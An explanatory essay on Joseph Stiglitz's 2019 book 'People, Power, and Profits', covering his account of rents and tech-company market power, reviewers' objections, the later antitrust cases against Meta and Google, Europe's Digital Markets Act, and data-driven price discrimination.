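# Big tech, data and AI in Joseph Stiglitz's "People, Power, and Profits" (2019)

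## The book, its central argument and its reviewers

Joseph Stiglitz is an American economist at Columbia University. He shared the 2001 Nobel prize in economics for work on markets in which one side knows more than the other, and Columbia Magazine highlights his interest in the power that information gives people over those who lack it. He chaired President Bill Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers in the 1990s and later became chief economist of the World Bank.

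W. W. Norton published Joseph Stiglitz's *People, Power, and Profits: Progressive Capitalism for an Age of Discontent* on 23 April 2019. The book explains why the American economy has grown more slowly since about 1980, why most of the gains went to people at the top, and what government could do about it. Technology is one of its subjects, along with finance, globalization and the decline of trade unions.

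### Creating wealth and extracting it

The argument of *People, Power, and Profits* rests on a distinction between two ways of getting rich. Stiglitz calls it wealth creation when someone adds to what society produces, and wealth extraction when someone takes from others "through one form of exploitation or another". An inventor who earns high profits for a few years, until imitators catch up, is creating wealth, while a lender who misleads borrowers is extracting it. Both activities appear as profit in a company's accounts, so a rising stock market does not show which is more common in a country.

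Economists call much of what extraction yields "rent", meaning income from owning something scarce or protected, such as land, a patent or a monopoly, beyond what was needed to prompt work or investment. A monopolist's rent comes from market power, the ability to keep prices above costs (or wages below the competitive level) without losing most customers or workers.

In a hypothetical town with a single internet provider, connecting a household costs the company $30 a month, including a normal return for its investors. If it had several rivals, the price would settle near $30 and 1,000 households would subscribe. Without rivals, it charges $50 and 700 households subscribe. The company collects a rent of $20 from each of them, which moves $14,000 a month from customers to shareholders. The other 300 households go without a service that was worth at least what it cost to supply, and nobody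 gains what they lose. This is why Stiglitz holds that market power can shrink the national income as well as redistribute it. He adds that rents also do slower damage, because talented people pursue them instead of going into research, and savers buy land instead of financing new factories.

Stiglitz infers that rents have grown by subtracting the shares of labor and capital from national income. Labor's share, leaving out the top 1 percent of workers, fell from 75 percent in 1980 to 60 percent in 2010. He estimates capital's income by multiplying the value of the country's capital stock by a rate of return, made up of the interest on safe government bonds plus a premium for risk. He argues that both parts of that rate have fallen, so capital's share has fallen too, and the share going to rents must have risen.

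Stiglitz's method depends on a risk premium that nobody observes directly. If investors still demand as much for bearing risk as they used to, some of what he counts as rent is an ordinary return on capital. The labor figure also leaves out bankers and chief executives, so part of its fall reflects pay moving to the highest earners. Still, he has a separate estimate that supports the same conclusion. Mordecai Kurz, an economist at Stanford, attributed about 80 percent of the stock-market value of listed firms to rents, with much of it in information technology.

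### What "progressive capitalism" means

Stiglitz still sees a role for markets. In an interview with The Economist, he described progressive capitalism as the basis of "a new balance between the market, the state and civil society". Companies would still compete, and people would still get rich by inventing things. Government would write rules that make extraction harder, pay for public goods such as basic research, and insure people against large risks such as long unemployment. In some markets, it would also run a "public option", such as a basic mortgage or pension plan, to compete with private ones.

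Stiglitz bases his case for such a large government role on textbook economics. Unregulated markets work well only where competition is strong, buyers and sellers are well informed, and nobody's actions harm bystanders. Stiglitz thinks real markets never meet those conditions and often fall far short of them. He also thinks the rich have used their money to write the rules in their favor, and concludes, "Before economic reform there will have to be political reform."

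### Where technology fits

Stiglitz presents most of his diagnosis in chapters 1 to 7 and most of his program in chapters 8 to 11. He discusses technology in three chapters. In chapter 3 he explains how companies gain and defend market power, with Microsoft, Google and Facebook among his examples. Chapter 6, "The Challenge of New Technologies", covers lost jobs, the use of personal data and the manipulation of voters through social media. In chapter 9 he returns to workers and proposes retraining, public investment and a job guarantee, under which the government would employ anyone able and willing to work who cannot find a job.

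In chapter 6, Stiglitz argues that advances in technology should be a blessing but can, "and likely will", impoverish large parts of the population unless people act together through government. Because these advances raise output, a country could compensate everyone who loses and still leave its innovators better off than before. But the market doesn't make the winners compensate the losers, so this requires taxes, rules and public spending.

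Stiglitz is more confident about some remedies than others. He writes that unemployment and falling wages "could easily be addressed" if the political will existed. For data and online manipulation, he lists many possible rules but concedes at the end of the chapter that the solutions are not clear.

Stiglitz was writing about the artificial intelligence of 2018. His main example is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Se-dol in March 2016. He also writes about computers that do the work of radiologists, self-driving trucks that people then expected within a few years, and the software Google, Facebook and Amazon use to predict what each person will look at or pay. These systems play games, recognize patterns and make predictions. ChatGPT, which brought machine-written prose and computer code to the general public, came out in November 2022, more than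 three years after the book.

For the longer run, Stiglitz relies on a survey of AI experts by Katja Grace and colleagues. The experts expected machines to outdo people at translation by 2024 and at driving a truck by 2027, and saw a 50% chance that machines would outdo people at every task within 45 years. Stiglitz therefore worries most about workers in routine and low-skilled jobs, above all truck drivers. He also uses the example of radiologists to warn that even a doctor's degree offers no protection.

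### The verdicts

Most reviewers accepted Stiglitz's account of the problems but disagreed about his remedies. The reviewer for the Pakistani newspaper Dawn agreed with him on almost everything and thought his critics were mostly quarreling over details. The online magazine Impakter called the book a "must read", including its endnotes. The reviewer for Library Journal expected its remedies to please many readers, especially those who felt disenfranchised. The bookseller Abbey's quotes two more newspaper reviewers. Gavin Jacobson of the Financial Times called the book an "authoritative defence of government intervention", and Gerard Baker of The Times found its conclusions bleak and its prescriptions radical. Booksellers choose such quotations to sell books, so they are poor evidence of what else the two men thought.

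Daniel Drezner (2019), in *Stiglitz's prescriptions*, a review for The New York Times, was warmer about Stiglitz than about the book. He wrote that people in Washington had gently mocked Stiglitz for years and that perhaps more people should have taken him seriously. He advised the policy staffs of the 2020 Democratic presidential candidates to read the book and "cherry-pick its best ideas", and suggested that other readers could choose other books in a crowded genre.

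The reviewer for the New York Journal of Books disliked the book's "heated, partisan rhetoric" and saw in it a case for "more government at every turn". The complaint about tone is fair, because Stiglitz says he is writing an agenda for a renewed Democratic Party. The complaint about government goes too far, since he writes in chapter 7 that in many areas it is best to leave production to private firms, under regulation.

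### Can government be trusted with the job?

The deepest objection came from the free-market side. David Gordon (2019), reviewing *People, Power, and Profits* in The Quarterly Journal of Austrian Economics, argued that anyone who believes, as Stiglitz does, that the rich have captured the government should want a weaker government, not a stronger one. The interviewer for The Economist raised a similar worry with Stiglitz, comparing a dysfunctional state with more economic power to a toddler with a power drill.

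Stiglitz answered that private institutions fail too, citing the 2008 financial crisis as proof. He added that Social Security and Medicare, the American public programs for pensions and older people's health care, cost less to administer than comparable private services. In chapter 7, he describes "regulatory capture", in which companies bend their regulators to their own ends, as the source of many government failures. He looks to transparency, a free press and review by the courts to contain it. Gordon's claim that Stiglitz dismisses talk of capture does not match the chapter.

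Gordon has a stronger case than this suggests, though. Stiglitz himself blames the technology companies' political influence for the slowness of American data regulation, and the same companies would lobby against every rule he proposes. He therefore wants to reform voting and campaign finance first. Yet in chapter 8 he writes that no such reform can succeed while the gap in wealth is too large, and the gap will not close without reform. He hopes that mass movements working through a political party can break this circle. As evidence that money does not always decide elections, he mentions the defeats of Mitt Romney in 2012 and Jeb Bush in the 2016 primary, though Bush lost to Donald Trump, whose victory was not the kind Stiglitz hoped for.

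Drezner's doubts were more practical. Stiglitz wants the authorities to judge a merger by "the likely future shape of markets", but 75 pages later he admits that regulators often have poor information about where a market is going. Drezner found no explanation of how they would cope. Stiglitz says at that point only that human institutions are fallible and that American rule-making has done a creditable job. The problem matters most in technology, where a giant may buy a start-up years before anyone can tell whether it would have become a rival. Stiglitz also proposes undoing mergers afterwards, which needs less foresight, and suggests this for Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

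Drezner also complained that Stiglitz hardly considers whether voters would accept his program. He saw one exception, universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen), which he said Stiglitz rejects because the taxes would be politically impractical. But cost is the last of the reasons Stiglitz gives in chapter 9. He objects first that work matters to people and that a check does not restore the dignity lost through mass unemployment. Stiglitz told The Economist that polls show a vast majority behind his policies. The popular causes he lists in chapter 1 are gun control, the minimum wage, financial regulation, health care and college costs, but not rules for data or AI.

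Another reviewer, writing in Impakter, also misread Stiglitz on basic income. The reviewer thought his alternative was shorter working hours, and objected that France's 35-hour week had failed. Stiglitz does think people could live well on a 25-hour week, but his alternative to basic income is public employment.

### Capitalism as the yardstick

Gordon and the Marxists both asked by what standard Stiglitz judges capitalism. Gordon noted that Stiglitz treats prices above the level in the model of perfect competition as exploitation, even though he made his name by showing how badly that model describes real markets. Stiglitz could reply that he allows innovators high profits for a time and objects when they build barriers to make those profits permanent, but he does not say how long is too long. The dispute over a company like Google, which began with a better product and then stayed dominant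 for two decades, depends on that limit.

The reviewer in *Can capitalism be progressive?*, published by the CPBML, a British communist party, admired the book's attack on free-market economics but thought it absurd to conclude that capitalism should be saved if it is the danger. Stiglitz's brief answer is that a society needs a balance between individual and collective action, which the Soviet Union and Communist China lost in the first decades after their revolutions. As better examples, he offers market economies with larger states, especially Sweden.

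### The chapter that reviewers skipped

Reviewers barely discussed chapter 6, although the publisher's summary, which Columbia University reprints, gives a prominent place to technology companies' hoards of personal data and to the threat that new technologies pose to jobs. Drezner and the Marxist reviewer mentioned neither subject. The Impakter reviewer mentioned Silicon Valley only as the home of enthusiasts for basic income, and the Library Journal reviewer wrote just two words on the subject, "disruptive technology". The New York Journal of Books reviewer mentioned splitting Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, but as a point about monopoly. The Dawn review has two sentences on technology, one on the need to monitor AI, big data and gene sequencing, the other on Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook data. The Economist, which printed part of chapter 9, asked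 Stiglitz nothing about technology.

Gordon is the exception, and he criticizes a passage on consent. In it, Stiglitz discusses a proposal to give people ownership of their data, so that companies would have to ask and pay before using it. Stiglitz doubts that this would be enough, because people do not know what companies can do with the data or how well they guard it. Gordon concludes that Stiglitz thinks most people are irrational and need experts to control them, and he reads Stiglitz's suggestion of public lessons in spotting false news the same way.

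The passage is somewhat paternalistic, since Stiglitz likens selling one's data to joining a pyramid scheme or selling an organ. But he also gives a different reason, which Gordon's quotation replaces with an ellipsis: one person's data, combined with other people's, helps companies exploit everyone. A customer who sells her data for a small discount may therefore harm neighbors who agreed to nothing, however rational she is.

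## How technology companies gain market power, and the antitrust remedies

Stiglitz's worries about personal data depend on a few companies holding most of it. In chapters 3 and 6 he explains how companies such as Google and Facebook reached that position, why he expects them to keep it, and how the law might weaken it.

### How a company comes to dominate

Stiglitz writes that in much of the "new economy", a company spends heavily on research and development before it has any customers, and can then serve each extra customer for almost nothing. Suppose a search engine costs $100 million a year to develop, however many people use it. One company with 10 million users spends $10 on each. If five rivals divided those users equally, each would spend $50 per user to offer the same service. Economists call such a market a natural monopoly, because one firm can serve it more cheaply than several.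 Carmakers have large fixed costs too, but the global car market is large enough for many of them to reach an efficient size.

Network effects are another reason a single firm like Google or Facebook can easily dominate, Stiglitz (2019) argues in *Market Concentration Is Threatening the U.S. Economy*. A social network is more useful to each member when more of her friends belong to it, so a new network with better software is still at a disadvantage because it starts with no members.

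Technology companies can gain market power without bad behavior, but Stiglitz charges that they then build barriers to entry, which keep rivals out even when profits are high enough to attract them. His main example is Microsoft, which had a near monopoly on operating systems for personal computers in the 1990s and saw Netscape, a start-up with a popular web browser, as a threat. Microsoft bundled its own browser, Internet Explorer, with Windows at no charge and showed users warnings that made them fear Netscape would not work properly on their machines. By the early 2000s hardly anyone used Netscape. Authorities on three continents barred Microsoft's practices, but its dominance continued until newcomers such as Firefox and Google broke into the browser market.

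Patents can serve the same purpose. Vlingo, a speech-recognition start-up, faced six lawsuits from a much larger company, Nuance. Vlingo won the first, but after $3 million in legal costs it agreed to let Nuance buy it.

Technology giants often buy young firms before they can grow into competitors, and usually before they are large enough to worry the antitrust authorities. Stiglitz calls this a preemptive merger. Both sides can profit from the deal. In a hypothetical market, the incumbent would earn $100 million a year alone, but if a newcomer competed with it, each would earn $30 million. Avoiding that competition is worth $70 million a year to the incumbent, so it can offer far more than the $30 million a year the newcomer would earn by staying independent. Customers have no part in the decision and lose the lower prices that competition would have brought.

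Stiglitz's examples are Facebook's purchases of the photo-sharing app Instagram, for $1 billion in 2012, and the messaging service WhatsApp, for $19 billion in 2014. He reasons that Facebook had the engineers to build similar apps itself, so it must have paid such high prices "to forestall competition". That doesn't quite follow, because engineers could have copied WhatsApp's software but not its hundreds of millions of users, who were the valuable part because of network effects. Better evidence of motive came out after the book, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two American antitrust agencies, sued Facebook in 2020 and quoted a 2008 email in which Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "it is better to buy than compete".

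Once a company is dominant, it collects more data about people than its rivals do and has no reason to share it. Stiglitz thinks this makes entry "harder, perhaps impossible", and expects companies to use the advantage to move into other markets. They also spend part of their profits on politics, which buys weaker enforcement and so more profit. He notes that George W. Bush's administration brought a record low number of antitrust cases to trial and that Barack Obama's did little better.

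### Measuring market power

The mechanism is plausible, but how much market power it has produced is uncertain. Mordecai Kurz estimates that rents make up about 80 percent of the value of listed companies. Kurz subtracts the capital a company owns from its market value and attributes the remainder to monopoly power. But accountants measure machines far better than software, brands or trained staff, so some of the remainder may be ordinary capital that nobody counted. In an endnote, Stiglitz cites work by Simcha Barkai showing that such intangible capital cannot explain the fall in capital's share of income. This is a fair answer for the economy as a whole, but a weaker one for Google or Facebook, which own costly data centers but also depend heavily on software and other intangible capital.

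Stiglitz also reports that concentration rose in 75 percent of American industries between 1997 and 2012, meaning the largest firms took a bigger share of sales. The figure comes from Gustavo Grullon, Yelena Larkin and Roni Michaely, whose published paper (2019) gives it as "over 75%" since the late 1990s. They also found higher profit margins where concentration rose most, and no significant gain in efficiency. But the average industry started from a low level of concentration and remained far from monopoly. A calculation by The Economist, which Stiglitz cites, put the average share of an industry's top four firms at 26 percent in 1997 and 32 percent in 2012.

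National concentration figures can also mislead about the choices people have. When a chain opens a store in a town that had only one, national concentration rises but the town gains a competitor. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg, Pierre-Daniel Sarte and Nicholas Trachter found that local concentration had fallen while national concentration rose, whereas Stiglitz writes that the problem is worse in local markets. He admits in his endnotes that some economists see no strong link between concentration and profits. His own example is that competition from Amazon forced other retailers to consolidate, yet their margins stayed low.

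Markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, seem a more direct measure of market power. Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger (2020) found that the average American markup rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. James Traina (2018) showed that most of the rise disappears if marketing and management count as costs of production. In an industry where an extra unit costs nothing to make, a company that charged no markup would never recover its research spending, so a high markup is compatible with ordinary profits. Stiglitz's own account of technology costs therefore implies that markups are least reliable as a measure of market power in the technology industry, which is his main concern.

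The most striking figure Stiglitz cites is an estimate by David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi that eliminating markups would raise American productivity by about 40 percent. The published version of their paper, *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2020), lowers the estimate to about 15 percent, still far above the 0.1 percent that Arnold Harberger estimated in 1954. The gain would come from moving workers and machines to firms that now hold back production to keep prices high. But the calculation takes existing technology as given and leaves out how its development was paid for. Market power probably grew enough to matter, but economy-wide averages cannot show whether a particular technology company abuses it.

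### Rewriting the antitrust rules

Stiglitz blames much of the growth in market power on judges who adopted the ideas of the Chicago School, a group of economists around Milton Friedman who held that markets are naturally competitive. Under that presumption, anyone who accuses a company of anticompetitive conduct must first prove that competition needs protecting. A former FTC staff member told him this was like having to prove "that water is wet".

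Stiglitz would put the burden of proof on the company. A practice that reduces competition would be illegal unless the company had strong evidence that it brings significant efficiency gains, that a good part of those gains go to people outside the company, and that they could not be achieved in a way that harms competition less. Microsoft, for example, could have shown that a free browser saved users money, but it would have had more trouble explaining why it also needed to frighten them away from Netscape.

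Stiglitz would forbid any merger with "a reasonable chance" of reducing competition in the foreseeable future. Drezner asked how regulators would know. Stiglitz's answer, in effect, is to accept that regulators will block more harmless mergers so that they approve fewer harmful ones. Some start-ups would then never find investors, because many investors count on selling to a larger company.

Stiglitz would also punish companies for abusing market power, however they acquired it. In the United States, a company that became dominant by fair means has great freedom in how it then behaves, while European authorities can still accuse it of abuse. He would bar powerful companies from entering businesses where they have a conflict of interest with their own customers, such as when Google opens an online store that competes with its advertisers. This goes further than banning favoritism because it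 removes the motive, so regulators don't have to detect each case.

### Break up Facebook or regulate it?

Stiglitz seems to hold two views on what to do about Facebook. In chapter 3 he suggests that it may be time to see whether Facebook should give up Instagram and WhatsApp, and in chapter 6 he calls this the least that the authorities should consider. Near the end of chapter 6, however, he writes that Facebook may be a natural monopoly, hard to break up and hard to regulate, and that a breakup might make regulation even harder. He concludes that there "may be no alternative" to declaring it a public utility under tight public oversight, like a power company.

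The two positions can be reconciled. Instagram and WhatsApp had their own users and ran as separate services before Facebook bought them, so selling them would not split a single network. A government could separate the three and then regulate any that remained a monopoly. Breaking up the Facebook network itself, however, would leave friends on different services.

The reasons for selling Instagram conflict with the reasons for regulating Facebook as a public utility. A sale makes sense if the market has room for Instagram to compete with Facebook, and public-utility status makes sense if it doesn't. Stiglitz never says what evidence would decide between them. Electricity regulators mostly control price, but Facebook charges its users nothing, so its regulator would have to supervise what people see, which has obvious dangers for free speech. Stiglitz relies on judges, Congress and civil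 society to prevent abuses, and concedes that this might not work in countries with weaker institutions.

### What counts as harm

American courts mostly judge companies by the consumer-welfare standard, under which a practice is harmful if it raises prices, reduces output or makes products worse. Its defenders point out that huge numbers of people use Google and Facebook for free. They add that a monopoly won by innovation is temporary, and that the hope of winning one drives companies to innovate. They consider it worse for a court to punish success by mistake, which discourages the next inventor, than to spare a monopoly by mistake, since the monopoly will in time attract rivals.

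Stiglitz replies that many of these innovations are worth little to society. Better-targeted advertising can earn a company a fortune by shifting sales from one seller to another. He thinks better ways of finding out how much each customer will pay have negative social value, because they take money from customers and make the economy less efficient. He also argues that an entrenched monopolist has less reason to innovate and puts its energy into defending its position. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Stiglitz traced his broader approach to Louis Brandeis and the Progressive Era, when reformers worried about concentrated political power as well as prices.

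The reply works for advertising and pricing, but it leaves out the research that the profits pay for. Google's advertising income supported DeepMind, whose AlphaGo is Stiglitz's own example of how far AI had come. Stiglitz doesn't try to weigh such research against the rents, as a full account would have to.

### Instagram and WhatsApp in court

In its lawsuit, the FTC sought to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook, now called Meta, as Stiglitz had suggested. On November 18, 2025, after a six-week trial, Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Meta. The FTC had defined a market for "personal social networking" in which Meta's rivals were Snapchat and a minor service called MeWe. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Boasberg found ample evidence that Meta also competes with TikTok and YouTube, and concluded that it has no monopoly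 in a market that includes them. He wrote in his *Memorandum Opinion* that it might once have made sense to separate social networking from social media, but "that wall has since broken down".

The change came largely from recommendation software. Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly* quotes Boasberg on the shift from friends' posts to "short unconnected videos recommended by AI". On appeal, Meta said friends' posts made up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). In October 2026, the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reports.

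TikTok's success counts against Stiglitz's claim about entry. It attracted a huge audience without Facebook's data or its record of who knows whom, because its software learns what people like from the videos they watch. ITIF's *A Very Heraclitean and Schumpeterian Decision* (2025) welcomes the ruling on similar grounds, drawing on the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who thought new technology would topple dominant firms. Still, TikTok belonged to ByteDance, a rich company that had grown up in China, where Facebook was blocked, and YouTube belongs to Google, so neither shows that a small start-up could do the same. Stiglitz writes in chapter 3 that it is "absurd" to deny market power just because some competition exists, and three giants competing for attention may still overcharge advertisers.

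The ruling leaves open the main question about the mergers. Dechert's *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025) quotes Boasberg as requiring proof that Meta has monopoly power now, whatever it had in the past. A company can therefore buy a rival, benefit for a decade and escape liability because the market has since changed. This strengthens Stiglitz's case for stopping such deals at the start, but it also shows how hard that would be. In 2012 a regulator would have had to foresee that Instagram could challenge Facebook and that TikTok, which did not yet exist, would challenge them both.

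### Google loses twice and stays whole

The two American cases against Google gave more support to Stiglitz's account of barriers to entry. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, partly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google also held illegal monopolies in advertising technology. Google runs both DFP, the software websites use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, an exchange that auctions the space. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) explains that Google unlawfully tied the two together and wrote rules that tilted the auctions, so websites paid too much. Google's conduct resembles Microsoft's against Netscape.

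Neither judge ordered a breakup. In September 2025 Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let it keep paying for default placement, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The data order matters for Stiglitz's argument because it treats a data advantage as a barrier that a court should lower. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that a year later Brinkema declined to order the sale of AdX or DFP, calling a sale "neither realistic nor needed". Google must instead let rival exchanges work with DFP on the same terms as AdX for six years; the government had asked for fifteen.

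Montoya thinks these rules could open the market if the court enforces them, but objects that Google has a record of replacing each tactic it drops with a new one. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that Google keeps its "dangerous competitive weapons". He works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government, yet he grants that Google first won the search market by making a better product. Stiglitz had such companies in mind when he asked for rules against abuse of market power, however a company gained it.

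American enforcers have lost all three of their attempts to break up a major technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. In the search case, Google argues on appeal that "competition on the merits" is never illegal, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). State governments want a ban on payments for default status. They argue that Google can otherwise buy "tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as reported in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Both sides have asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026.

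### Europe writes rules in advance

In 2019, Stiglitz doubted that American politics could deliver reform and thought Europe would have to take the lead. The European Union did so with its Digital Markets Act, whose main obligations took effect in March 2024. The act applies to "gatekeepers", very large platforms that stand between businesses and their customers. Regulators identify gatekeepers mainly by size. They do not have to show that a company gained its position unfairly or start by defining a market, the step on which the case against Meta failed.

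Several of the duties resemble Stiglitz's proposals. A gatekeeper may not rank its own services above those of competitors, or use the private data of businesses on its platform to compete against them. It must also tell the European Commission about planned purchases of other digital companies. But the law stops short of his structural remedies. A gatekeeper may still compete with its own customers, and notification does not block a preemptive merger. In April 2025 the Commission issued its first fines under the law, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta, which are small sums for companies that earn tens of billions a year.

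### New rivals in AI

When *People, Power, and Profits* came out, OpenAI was a small research laboratory and Anthropic did not exist. Both now build AI models that rival Google's, so a lead in personal data does not make entry nearly impossible in AI generally. The newcomers trained their systems mostly on text and computer code, much of it from the public web, and Google's records of individuals' searches gave it no decisive advantage in that kind of training.

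Other parts of Stiglitz's mechanism fit AI better. Training a leading model costs a great deal before it earns any revenue, which keeps the number of serious competitors small. But every answer uses computing power, so serving customers is not nearly free, and the largest company's cost advantage is smaller than in search. The entrants also needed the incumbents' money and data centers. Microsoft financed much of OpenAI's growth, and Amazon and Google both bought stakes in Anthropic. Unlike a preemptive merger, an investment leaves the young company independent, but it gives the older company a share of the profits and perhaps some influence over a competitor.

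The new rivals have helped Google in court. Montoya notes that Brinkema gave AI's potential to disrupt online advertising as one reason against a breakup, and that Mehta had reasoned similarly about search. Montoya believes Google has instead used AI to strengthen its position in search. Google can offer its AI to people who already use its search engine, much as Microsoft offered Internet Explorer to Windows users. Mehta saw this risk, and his ban on exclusive contracts covers Google's AI app, Gemini, as well as its search engine.

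## Personal data, individual prices and privacy

Market power let Standard Oil and US Steel charge everyone more. In chapter 6, Stiglitz argues that today's technology companies can go further, because data and AI help them work out what each customer will pay, which temptations she finds hard to resist and which messages might change her vote. He uses "Big Data" to mean the mass of information that firms such as Google, Facebook and Amazon hold on each person.

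### Prices that depend on where people live

Price discrimination means charging different customers different prices for the same thing, for reasons other than the cost of serving them. Stiglitz's main example is Staples, the American office-supplies chain. He writes that Staples could tell whether people in a zip code had a competing store nearby and charge them more online if they did not.

His source is a Wall Street Journal investigation from December 2012. The reporters found Staples.com offering a stapler to one woman for $15.79 and the same stapler to another, a few miles away, for $14.29, according to TheBlaze's *Think You're Getting a Good Deal?* (2012). The lower price tended to appear within 20 miles of an OfficeMax or Office Depot. According to a passage quoted in mathbabe's *Staples.com rips off poor people; let's take control of our online personas* (2013), distance to a rival's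 store seemed to explain more than 90 percent of the pattern. About a third of the products tested had two prices, which differed by 8 percent on average.

The Journal's findings therefore support Stiglitz's main claim about Staples. But he adds that the zip codes with higher prices "house predominantly minorities", which the Journal did not report. Its reporters tested several factors, including race, and found that distance to a rival's store was by far the strongest predictor of price. Seim and Sinkinson (2016), in *Mixed Pricing in Online Marketplaces*, reanalyzed the Journal's data and found the high price more common far from rival stores and in zip codes with few businesses. Many such places are rural, and rural America is whiter than the country as a whole. The Journal did find that areas with discounts had higher average incomes, which would have supported a claim about poverty better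 than one about race.

Staples also used much cruder methods than those Stiglitz fears. It needed only a zip code, which it apparently inferred from the visitor's internet address. Its website then showed one of two prices at random, with the odds of the high price varying by location. Seim and Sinkinson suggest that this let Staples charge loyal customers the high price while bargain hunters came back later and got the low one.

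Stiglitz's other case is insurance. He says companies set prices by zip code according to their market power as well as the risk, and that minority areas pay more. He cites no source, but the racial claim has better support here. ProPublica's *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas* compared more than 100,000 premiums in four states with insurers' claim payouts in each zip code. Every premium was for the same driver, a 30-year-old woman with a safe record. Some large insurers charged 30 percent more on average in mostly minority zip codes than in whiter ones with similar claim costs.

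Regulators in California and Illinois rejected the method. The California regulators pointed out that one company's losses in a zip code can differ from the industry average. But when the reporters used losses that the insurer Nationwide had disclosed in California, the gap grew from 14 to 21 percent. They could not establish the cause, but suggested it might be old habits of discrimination or side effects of the insurers' formulas. Stiglitz's explanation, market power, fits a newer technique called price optimization, which can raise premiums for customers who don't shop around. Maryland banned it in 2014. ProPublica notes that nobody had studied its effect on minority neighborhoods.

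Pricing by area can also cost richer people more. In *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting*, Larson, Mattu and Angwin examined The Princeton Review's prices for online tutoring for the SAT, a college-entrance test. Asians were 1.8 times as likely as other people to get a higher quote, and residents of high-income zip codes were twice as likely as poorer people to get one.

### Unfair, but is it inefficient?

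Stiglitz objects that price discrimination is unfair and that it "undermines the efficiency of the economy". An example shows that these are separate objections. One seller can make a good for $2 a unit, and two buyers each want one.

Suppose a product costs the seller $2 and two buyers value it at $10 and $7. The seller's best single price is $7, which earns a profit of $5 from each buyer, or $10 in all. Charging $10 would lose one buyer and earn only $8. If the seller knew what each buyer would pay, it would charge them $10 and $7. The same people would get the same goods, but the buyer who values the product more would pay the seller an extra $3.

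Now suppose the buyers value it at $10 and $5. A single price of $5 would earn a profit of only $6, so the seller charges $10 and the second buyer goes without. With individual prices, the seller would also sell her one for $5. That sale creates $3 of value, because she gets something worth $5 to her that cost $2 to make.

| Buyers' valuations | Pricing | Seller's profit | Buyers' gain | Total gain |
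|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $7 | One price, $7 | $10 | $3 | $13 |
| $10 and $7 | Individual prices | $13 | $0 | $13 |
| $10 and $5 | One price, $10 | $8 | $0 | $8 |
| $10 and $5 | Individual prices | $11 | $0 | $11 |

If one customer values a product at $10 and another values it at $7, Stiglitz is right that the seller gains from individual prices only what the customers lose. His claim about efficiency fails if the second customer values the product at $5 and the seller would otherwise charge everyone $10. Individual prices then increase the total benefit to the seller and customers because the second customer can also buy, although the seller keeps all of the increase.

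Stiglitz concedes in an endnote that perfect price discrimination can be efficient, but he answers that real sellers discriminate imperfectly. If the seller facing valuations of $10 and $7 misjudges the second buyer one time in five, asks her for $8 and loses the sale, its average profit is $12. That is more than the $10 it would earn from a single price, but the total gain falls from $13 to $12. A seller can therefore profit from pricing that leaves society poorer.

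Guessing what a customer would pay also takes effort. Stiglitz told Fitch to picture a bazaar, where a rug seller tries to find out how much the customer would pay while the customer tries to find out how little the seller would accept. Online shoppers also have reason to conceal what they would pay. The blog mathbabe proposed tools to disguise shoppers' locations from Staples and offered a dime for every dollar they saved. All this work changes who gets the money without producing anything else. In Julia Angwin's interview for The Markup, *How AI Could Undermine an Efficient Market Economy* (2022), Stiglitz added that the companies best at extracting money from customers will prosper, instead of those best at satisfying them, and that "real innovation will diminish".

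Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra (2023) ran pricing experiments at ZipRecruiter, a website where employers pay to advertise jobs. They estimated that, compared with the best single price, individual prices would raise profits by 19 percent and reduce customers' total gains, even though more than 60 percent of customers would pay less.

Stiglitz says the United States already has a law against price differences unrelated to cost, the Robinson-Patman Act of 1936, but rarely enforces it. He overstates the act's reach, because it mainly protects businesses that buy from the same supplier and compete with each other. Stricter enforcement would do little for a household shopping online.

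### Weaknesses and votes

The calculations above treat what a buyer will pay as a measure of what the good is worth to her, but Stiglitz gives a reason to doubt this. He writes that AI could detect people with addictive personalities and tempt them to the nearest casino. He borrows the economist Richard Thaler's idea of a war within each person between an impulsive self and a more deliberate one, and fears that companies will join in "on behalf of our lesser selves". A sale made by catching someone at a weak moment does not prove that the buyer is better off.

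FTC staff (2025) later described a similar technique in a study whose examples are all hypothetical. In the example, when a visitor to a betting website hesitates and moves the cursor toward the button that closes the page, the site shows a pop-up of popular sporting events to keep him there.

Stiglitz is even more troubled by political manipulation. He writes that Cambridge Analytica's backers, including the family of the wealthy investor Robert Mercer, showed how it could be done in the 2016 American election. The consultancy had obtained data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never opened the personality quiz that collected it. It is much less certain whether the data changed many votes.

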